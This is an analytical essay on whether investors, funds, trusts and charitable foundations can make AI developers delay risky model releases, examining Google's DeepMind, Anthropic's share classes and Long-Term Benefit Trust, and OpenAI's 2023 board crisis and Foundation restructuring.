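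Rosenbacke and colleagues make the case for AI specifically. The same funds that own the developers, they write, own nearly every company that now uses AI to set prices, grant credit or diagnose patients, and a fund cannot hedge against failures across its whole portfolio. They want every fund to put three questions to the companies it holds:

1. Who inside the company can stop a release, and who answers for approving it?
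2. Which outsider reviews that decision, and what power does an objection from the outsider carry?
3. What will the company do once AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review them?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date and a number. It must also include either a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one. The funds would publish which companies had answered and vote accordingly.

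Elsewhere in the paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues are less optimistic about investors. They write that investors are betting on speed and will not let the developers slow down. They also concede that, until there is a law, contracts will bind only those willing to accept them. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their proposal gives funds an easy first step, but it doesn't show how much of the harm funds would bear or whether they would act on it.

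There are several reasons to doubt that they would. An index fund manager works for a fee. If its fund owns 1% of Harrow and 1% of companies that would bear 40% of the outside harm, blocking the release is worth $100 million to the people whose savings it manages. At a fee of 0.05% a year, the manager earns an extra $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one specialist who can read a safety test. Competing managers with the same shares get the benefit without paying anything. Such a manager also holds shares in thousands of companies, so its small team has little time for any one. Pension funds that manage their own money don't have the fee problem, because the whole gain goes to their members, but most hold less than 1%.

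Antitrust law is another obstacle. If a fund restrains only Harrow, a competitor may release a similar model and cause the same blackout. But if several funds together press all the developers to hold back, they may appear to be forming a cartel. Texas and ten other states made a similar claim in 2024 when they sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their holdings in coal companies. A fund that asks Rosenbacke's questions on its own and publishes the answers would run much less antitrust risk, because it isn't asking anyone to produce less.

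### How shareholders have voted on AI

Voting adds very little to a fund's expenses, since the fund already votes at every annual meeting. If diversified owners are willing to restrain AI developers at all, they should at least vote for resolutions requesting information.

In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American federation of trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and the proposal received 37.5% of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, three proposals in June 2025 sought reports on the risks of its AI to free speech, public welfare and human rights. All three failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). In June 2026 Alphabet (2026) recommended voting against every shareholder proposal, and all of them failed. Boardroom Alpha lists three that were about AI, covering the board's oversight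 of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of data.

One such resolution at Alphabet, on AI and data, won 12.37% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. That figure is misleading because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. At the 2026 meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31%, but it would have won an estimated 96% without the ten-vote shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The holders of those shares must therefore have cast about two-thirds of the votes. If they had similar weight in the vote on the data resolution, and all opposed it, then roughly 38% of the other votes were in favour, almost exactly the level at Apple, which has no such shares.

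The founders' votes are why these resolutions have no chance at Alphabet, but most of the other votes probably went against the data report too. The same kind of investors voted almost unanimously for equal voting rights, so they will oppose management when their own power is at stake. The AI resolutions are an imperfect test of investors' support for safety, because they asked for reports about data, speech or misinformation. An owner could think such reports useless and still want a dangerous model held back. Large owners can also raise safety with directors in private, where outsiders can't see the results.

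Shareholders may get fewer chances to vote in future. Amazon tried to keep seven resolutions on various subjects off its 2026 ballot, and none of them reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The year before, when staff at the US securities regulator still reviewed companies' requests to exclude resolutions, four of the twelve that Amazon tried to keep off the ballot went to a vote.

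### Whether a special structure can resist the money

If most financiers gain from an early release, a developer might protect itself by giving control to people with no money in the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. Weiss argues that this protects a company much less than it appears to, because the company depends on whoever supplies its cash and computers, whatever its charter says about votes.

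Weiss illustrates this with a start-up controlled by a perfectly public-spirited steward. The start-up can add a safety feature that raises its product's value to society by 10 and lowers its profit somewhat. It has almost no cash, and its only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless it releases the product at once. The result depends on the product's value to society without the feature.

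| Value without the feature | Value with it | Steward's choice if left alone | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | Lets the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature, then releases | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature, then releases | Releases without the feature | 10 |

In the last row the steward gives in because a somewhat unsafe product still does more good than a closed company. Only a steward who refused every risk could ignore the threat, and such a steward would also block many useful products. Weiss adds that an outside steward usually knows less about the technology than the founders do, and could miss a danger or imagine one.

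But the investor may be bluffing. It would lose its whole stake if the company closed, but only some of its profit if the steward added the safety feature. A steward who understood this could add the feature and wait for the investor to back down. The example also assumes that the company has only one investor and no cash. A developer with many eager investors can replace one that makes threats, though a company that loses billions every quarter still has to satisfy investors as a group. That dependence would also let a financier demand the delay if it wanted one, so Weiss's argument doesn't settle whether financiers would push for safety or against it.

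There is little experience with such structures. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in an abstract on LexBlog, find only one earlier case in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could overrule investors, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They judge that the arrangement hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. Variant is more hopeful and lists separating control from money as one of two safeguards that have worked at older companies. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Weiss says that his conclusion does not mean the idea is doomed and that other designs may work better.

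### Google's refusal of DeepMind's request

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had a single very rich financier, Google. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. According to 9to5Google, the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, meant to stop Google from taking unilateral control of DeepMind's technology. The board would have had sole control of any artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Google never made clear who sat on the board.

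DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. The founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google reportedly replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* put DeepMind's losses at £477 million in 2019 alone. A review board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind responded that it had operational autonomy and Google's full support.

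DeepMind's founders had a signed agreement and a special board, two protections that developers now rely on, but the owner still decided how much independence they got. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. The unit's new head reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees said that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

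These reports describe a dispute over structure, and they don't show Google releasing a model that DeepMind wanted to hold back. Google's money may even have protected DeepMind for a time. Sebastian Mallaby argues in a biography of Hassabis, described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that the money spared DeepMind the constant fundraising that occupies OpenAI and Anthropic. A parent company with a large business of its own also has more to lose from a disaster than a venture fund does.

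Mallaby blames competition for the later haste. According to a *Book review* of the biography, developers had been fairly cautious about releasing models until the public embraced ChatGPT, and a few months afterwards Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". But Google had refused DeepMind's request more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the competition that followed ChatGPT can't explain the refusal.

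## Anthropic's large investors, who hold shares without votes

Google owned all of DeepMind, so its refusal ended the argument. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and Amazon owns 14.6%, but neither company's shares carry a vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes both figures from the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing.

### Five classes of shares

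Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to the cover page of its *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus. Most companies whose shares carry unequal votes have two classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
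| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has one share | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share wins every general vote by itself. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The public can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

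A founder who sells or gives away shares keeps an equal say over Class F. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares at the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so each would still have a stake of about $4 billion after the gifts.

The founders' share was added after the first confidential draft of the prospectus, which left control with the LTBT alone, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no fixed expiry date, but if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, it lapses after a 450-day transition, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Replacing those directors would take time, because the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's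 *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers could vote, but only within the 49.9%.

### Who could order the six-month delay

If Anthropic's newest model failed its safety test and the managers wanted to release it anyway, any four of the seven directors could order the six-month delay. The board's safety and risk committee could bring the matter to the full board. When Anthropic listed its shares, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

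If the directors refused, the LTBT could replace the four it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to hear about the failed test, find willing candidates, put them on the board and wait for them to vote. They might manage that in three weeks if they had prepared. According to Zinner, one of the four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three of the seven board seats alone.

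The trustees' backgrounds also matter, since they would have to judge whether a test result justified removing directors. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems a fair description of their careers, although a trustee can hire technical advisers. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so they could also appoint a specialist to the empty seat.

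Amazon and Google have no part in any of these steps. They can vote only where the law requires it, and that exception is narrow. Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would harm that class's own rights. A decision about whether to release a model wouldn't trigger such a vote.

The same arrangement works much better when Anthropic wants the delay. An investor who preferred an immediate release couldn't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. The investor would also find it hard to complain of not being told, because Anthropic warned buyers of its stock that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

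### Who can overrule the trust

The rules for changing the trust limit how strong it can be. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it disclosed what it called failsafe provisions, which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic defended the provisions by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

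The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic hadn't published the thresholds for overruling the trust, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large investors could do it. A later critic, whose argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. This critic suspected that fundraising and competition drove the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules did.

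The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees do so together. The founders' 50.1% apparently isn't enough alone, because the Class T share has its own amendment conditions, separate from ordinary shareholder votes. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees a vote on a few matters but no money.

The new rule answers part of the critics' objection, because Amazon and Google can't abolish a trust that blocks a profitable release. But they also can't defend the trust if the founders and staff, who can overrule it and own a great deal of Anthropic stock, turn against it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, who also held valuable shares, joined its investors in pressing for the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Anthropic's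 employees might act differently, since many joined because of its stated concern for safety, but nobody will know until the trust does something that costs them money.

### What Amazon and Google bought, and what they sell

Some of Amazon's convertible notes became shares when Anthropic went public. By June 2026 Amazon had committed up to $33 billion in total, including tranches that depended on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by the investment site Augment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an exhibit to the October filing limits Amazon's stake to 12%. The final prospectus puts the stake above that level, so either the parties changed the limit or the limit counts shares differently.

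The notes gave Amazon much less power than an ordinary loan would have. Suppose Amazon had lent $1 billion through a note that it could convert into shares now worth $5 billion. If Anthropic broke a promise in the note, Amazon could demand its $1 billion back, but it would give up the $5 billion in shares. Anthropic's managers would have little reason to fear that demand. Anthropic's actual notes had also risen sharply in value. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The $72.4 billion was a non-cash loss, recorded because the shares Anthropic owed the holders had become far more valuable.

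Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion if it met certain conditions, and the exhibits let Google tie its funding to revenue targets. Such targets discourage the six-month delay, because Anthropic earns nothing from a model it holds back. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing, which counted towards the $20 billion. The chip maker AMD also bought $2.5 billion of stock, which counted towards a $5 billion commitment that had depended on delivering and installing its chips. The two companies thus gave up their conditions on about $12.5 billion. Google can still withhold the remaining $10 billion or so if Anthropic doesn't meet the conditions, but Anthropic raised about $117 billion, after fees, from the listing and the private sale that accompanied it.

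Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on. When Anthropic announced its last private funding round, it described agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and its partner for training models. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, more than eleven times what Google paid for its shares at the listing.

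Even a supplier with orders this large might not oppose a delay. Anthropic has already committed most of the money, so it would normally have to pay for the computing whether or not it released the new model on time. The supplier might lose very little from a six-month delay. It would start to worry if repeated delays made Anthropic unable to pay or unwilling to order more.

Google also sells competing AI models. If Anthropic waited six months, some customers would probably buy from Google instead, and Google might gain more from those sales than it lost on its 13.4% stake. It could therefore want the delay for reasons unrelated to safety, so Anthropic's directors would have good reason to distrust a request for caution from Google, even if the request was sound. Amazon trains models too, but it also resells Anthropic's model Claude to its cloud customers, so a delay could reduce its sales.

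The contractual rights that Zinner found in the prospectus are commercial. They cover when Anthropic can draw on promised money, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Zinner describes nothing like a right to be told about a failed safety test or to refuse consent to a release.

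Broadcom's contract shows how such terms could still affect a safety decision. In it, Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Even if Broadcom never asks for anything, the growing debt gives Anthropic's managers one more reason to bring in revenue early.

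Anthropic buys computing from several companies, which makes it less vulnerable to a supplier that threatens to cut it off, and customers can get Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But nobody could replace five gigawatts of computing capacity in three weeks, so the threat would still be powerful, though carrying it out might breach the supplier's contract.

### Investors who wanted a say in safety

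A few of Anthropic's investors bought shares partly because they cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He had also backed DeepMind. Semafor reported in April 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to have some influence over them and thought he had failed. He welcomed Anthropic's attention to safety but worried that the money had helped create one more company racing to develop AI.

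Early investors like Tallinn have the most influence when a company needs money and few others will provide it. If they help the company grow, larger investors arrive and the company no longer needs the early ones. An early investor may still have done some good if his money replaced that of someone who would have pushed for speed, but this is almost impossible to check.

Three impact investors, who look for social results as well as a financial return, put a total of $7.5 million into Anthropic, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Even if their shares had since grown a hundredfold, they would own about 0.05% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. They can't win a vote, but they can talk to the founders and could probably meet the $2 million threshold for suing the directors of a listed public benefit corporation.

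Anthropic raised much larger sums from investors whose influence its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared. In a leaked memo that WIRED published in July 2025, he told staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that he was not thrilled about enriching authoritarian rulers, but he thought it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. He wanted investors who would receive only a financial return. Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

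In the memo, Amodei conceded that investors without votes could still gain "soft power", because the hope of more money in later rounds would make their requests harder to refuse. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything further, and to refuse if investors asked for more, such as large data centres in the Gulf. A state fund that wanted a dangerous model held back could use the same soft power, but only while Anthropic needed more of its money.

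### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter (2026) doubt that the trustees are a better choice to make Anthropic's safety decisions, even if investors can't get much influence over those decisions. They warn that guardians who don't answer to anyone with money in the company may hurt both the investors and the mission, a danger they call the Ben & Jerry's risk.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. The board largely chose its own members, as Anthropic's trustees do. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. A year after the announcement, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in the West Bank. The board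 sued, and the parties settled in December 2022.

This episode fits Fried and Reiter's judgment well. The investors suffered from a boycott they hadn't chosen, and the ice cream stayed on sale where the board had wanted to stop selling it, now under an owner the board had no say over.

The Unilever dispute is a weaker guide to Anthropic. The guardians lost because Unilever still controlled the business and could sell part of it without their consent. Amazon and Google couldn't do this at Anthropic, because selling the company's main business would require approval from a board whose majority is elected by the trust, and then from shareholders in a vote the founders control. A dispute over a boycott also has little in common with one over a failed safety test. Many of Unilever's shareholders and customers disagreed with the aim of the boycott. Nearly every investor would agree that an AI model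 shouldn't help anyone attack a power grid, but they would disagree about how likely that was and how much it was worth spending to prevent it.

Letting investors remove trustees who do damage might defeat the purpose of having trustees. Investors would most want to dismiss them for blocking a profitable release, which is when trustees would be most useful. A very high threshold for removal, or a one-year waiting period, would reduce this conflict. Trustees could then delay a release by six months before anyone could replace them, and investors could still remove trustees who had been useless or destructive for years. Anthropic has instead given its founders and employees the power to overrule the trustees. They know the technology much better than Amazon's finance department does, but they also gain from an early release.

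### Whether Anthropic can afford to slow down

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment of new models. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, however, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that the business plan centers on having AI systems help build their successors, and that Anthropic says it will lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this will find it very hard to hold back a model that could speed up its own research.

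Money is a smaller obstacle than it may look. Of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion from the listing would cover more than a year and a half of payments at that rate, and Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion that the company already had. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter on revenue of about $17 billion. If a six-month delay halved customers' spending for the whole period while costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $18 billion, less than a sixth of the money raised in the listing.

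Anthropic can therefore afford one delay, and probably several, but it couldn't keep delaying indefinitely. Its computing commitments run for years and assume that revenue will keep growing, so a long slowdown would eventually leave it paying for computing it couldn't use profitably. The cash also means that Anthropic no longer needs the investors who might have insisted on caution. In 2025, it would have seriously considered a fund's offer of $10 billion on condition that a model passed a safety test, but after the listing it could decline.

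Shareholders would struggle to hold Amodei to his promise in court. If he had made it while planning the opposite, buyers of the stock could sue for fraud. If he meant it and later changed his mind, their case would be weak, particularly because a promise to "pace" sets no date or speed. The directors could turn the promise into a rule with a test and a waiting period, and the trust could replace directors who refused, but the founders and employees could then overrule the trust.

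## OpenAI's financiers and its controlling foundation

Anthropic now has enough cash to refuse an investor's conditions. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in one quarter of 2026, so it is less able to refuse them. The first OpenAI financier to seek a say over safety was a charitable funder, when OpenAI was still only a charity.

### A board seat for $30 million

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, agreed to give it $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that this partnership was a more important reason for the grant than anything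 the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

By early 2018 he was one of four directors, according to OpenAI. The other three had all co-founded the organisation, so he could raise a safety concern but needed to persuade at least two of them to win a vote on it.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, at its reviews, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Its public answers give few specifics. Karnofsky later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the board seat had let his organisation help with governance at a crucial early time, and that the grant was neither one of its better ones nor one of its worse ones. He didn't name a decision that the seat had changed. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns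 and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

Critics doubted the bargain from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI gained more from the endorsement of people who worried about AI than from the money. Moskovitz denies that the seat was sold and describes it as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. On either account, OpenAI could have managed without the $30 million, so a threat to withhold the remaining payments would not have swayed it.

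The seat may have mattered more after Karnofsky gave it up in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She didn't represent Open Philanthropy, but she was one of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. Microsoft had no board seat at the time, although it had invested about $13 billion, more than 400 times the size of the grant.

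### How Microsoft helped to bring Sam Altman back

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The people involved have given conflicting reasons for the dismissal. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, then told staff the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology would benefit all of humanity, and some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast. But Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the decision had nothing to do with safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI afterwards,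 also found that concern about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal. Toner said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. In a later interview she accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without fearing any particular model, and if he had misinformed the directors about safety checks, they couldn't have judged a model properly. None of the accounts describes a failed test or a release that the directors wanted to stop. The crisis was therefore a contest over who controlled OpenAI, and it is only indirect evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a six-month delay.

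Microsoft had no vote in that contest, but OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had reportedly paid only part of its latest $10 billion investment by then, much of it as computing credit, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. It didn't publicly threaten to withhold anything, but the directors could infer that OpenAI would be in serious trouble without Microsoft's computers, while Microsoft could sell products based on the existing models for some time without OpenAI.

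Microsoft's job offers were much more visible. On November 20, the company announced it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). They wrote in a letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer also publicly offered to match their pay.

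The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone with $2 million of stock to sell could have lost most of it if the company fell apart. Microsoft, which wasn't a party to that sale, gave employees who already wanted Altman back a way to threaten to leave without risking their salaries.

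Microsoft's public conduct suggests that it wanted to keep the team whose models it sold, whether at OpenAI or on its own payroll. It achieved this within five days. A supplier that powerful could presumably also get a dangerous release postponed within three weeks, but it would have fewer means of doing so. The job offers worked because the staff wanted what Microsoft wanted. If the staff had wanted to release the model, Microsoft could only have threatened to withhold computing power, which would also have hurt its own customers.

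### Pressure from people who aren't shareholders

OpenAI's founders expected trouble from investors and denied them votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why that wasn't enough. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies with a social purpose lose that purpose.

Suppose a woman owns 100 shares in a chemical company that takes care not to pollute a river. A bidder who plans to save money by polluting it offers shareholders $5 a share above the market price. She would vote against pollution if the choice were hers. But her 100 shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so refusing would lose her $500 without protecting the river. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and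 keep bidders away. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. They suggest that founders can resist it by taking power from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal voting rights or a board like a charity's.

OpenAI had such a board, and no bidder could have overridden it by buying shares. The chapter argues that the structure failed to account for "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. They have influence without votes because an AI developer can't quickly replace its researchers or its computers. By paying them partly in shares, OpenAI gave its most powerful stakeholders the same interest in profit as the investors it had tried to restrain.

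This explains the board's defeat better than it explains what the employees wanted. They may have signed the letter to protect their share sale, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the directors had told them almost nothing. Their motive matters for safety because employees who care mainly about their shares would resist a six-month delay, while those who were angry about an unexplained dismissal might accept one if the directors showed them the test results.

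Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the 2023 directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who cared about safety left, and so did leading safety researchers. His account of the events is fair, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had done nothing, and some of those researchers might have left anyway.

### SoftBank's deadline and the attorneys general

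After the crisis, OpenAI's structure still limited investors' profits. The earliest investors could receive at most a hundred times what they had put in, and OpenAI planned lower caps for later ones. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, says it would have created a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit that did charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety.

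SoftBank then made part of its funding for OpenAI conditional on the restructuring. On March 31, 2025, it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which co-investors would provide $10 billion, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete the restructuring by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank's board approved its own $22.5 billion share of the second payment in October, still subject to a condition.

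OpenAI was already considering restructuring before SoftBank signed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun to review OpenAI's intentions in October 2024, nearly six months earlier. SoftBank's condition made delay expensive, which shows that a developer will reorganise itself within nine months when enough money depends on it. The condition's purpose was financial, but an investor could have written a safety test into the same clause.

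Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, drew their power from charity law, not from any financial stake in the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the attorney general acts for the people it is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. The two officials could have sued to stop the restructuring, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted past SoftBank's deadline. The risk of delay probably strengthened their position, although neither has said so.

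They got a very different structure from the one OpenAI had first proposed. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company through a special class of shares, Class N. (At Anthropic, confusingly, Class N is the class without votes.) The main conditions are these:

| Condition | Who can use it | Main limit |
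|---|---|---|
| Choose and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The Foundation may give up the shares that carry this right |
| Halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | No listed test result obliges the committee to act |
| On safety and security, consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | Binds the company's directors | Outsiders can't easily prove what a director considered |
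| Consent to a change of mission, a sale of the company or new voting rights in board elections | The Foundation | Doesn't cover releases |
| 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | California's attorney general | To block the change, he would have to sue |

The third condition goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit against other interests, because the attorneys general ruled out such balancing on safety. *Amoral Drift*, published before the conditions existed, had expected the restructured company to have wide latitude in striking that balance.

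The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors receive. He may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other member of the Foundation's board had to be off it too, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

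Investors accepted these terms. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, in a deal that gave Microsoft about 27% of the company (Nolan, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, 2025). SoftBank paid its $22.5 billion on December 26, five days before the deadline, which brought its stake to about 11% (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). SoftBank had asked for a company with ordinary shares, and it evidently didn't object to the nonprofit's veto over releases strongly enough to withhold the money.

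### Whether the Foundation could halt a release

If OpenAI's next model failed its safety test and the managers wanted to release it in three weeks, the Safety and Security Committee could meet the same day and order a halt. The committee, which had four members in late 2025 according to UNB, wouldn't need a shareholder vote, a lawsuit or the consent of the company's board. No investor in any developer is known to have a right this strong.

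However, the committee can act only if it knows about the failure. Its chair receives what the company's directors receive, so if managers kept the result from the directors, he might not hear of it either. Toner's complaint about 2023 was similar. A contract requiring the tester to send results directly to the committee would avoid this problem.

Another problem is that the Foundation gains financially when a release makes OpenAI more valuable. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, in addition to its warrant. If new share issues have diluted its stake as much as Microsoft's, it now owns about 23%, worth nearly $290 billion at the November 2026 valuation.

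The invented figures used earlier for a large developer show how strong the conflict could be. An early release earned the company $20 billion but brought a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $1 trillion and everyone else $5 trillion. With 23% of the shares, the Foundation would gain $4.6 billion from the release and lose an average of $2.3 billion from the risk to the company, so purely as an investor it would be $2.3 billion better off allowing the release. The expected harm to outsiders is $50 billion, and the Foundation would prefer to delay if it counted more than 4.6% of that harm. A charity for all of humanity is supposed to count all of it, while an ordinary investor counts almost none. On these figures, the Foundation's duty clearly outweighs its financial interest.

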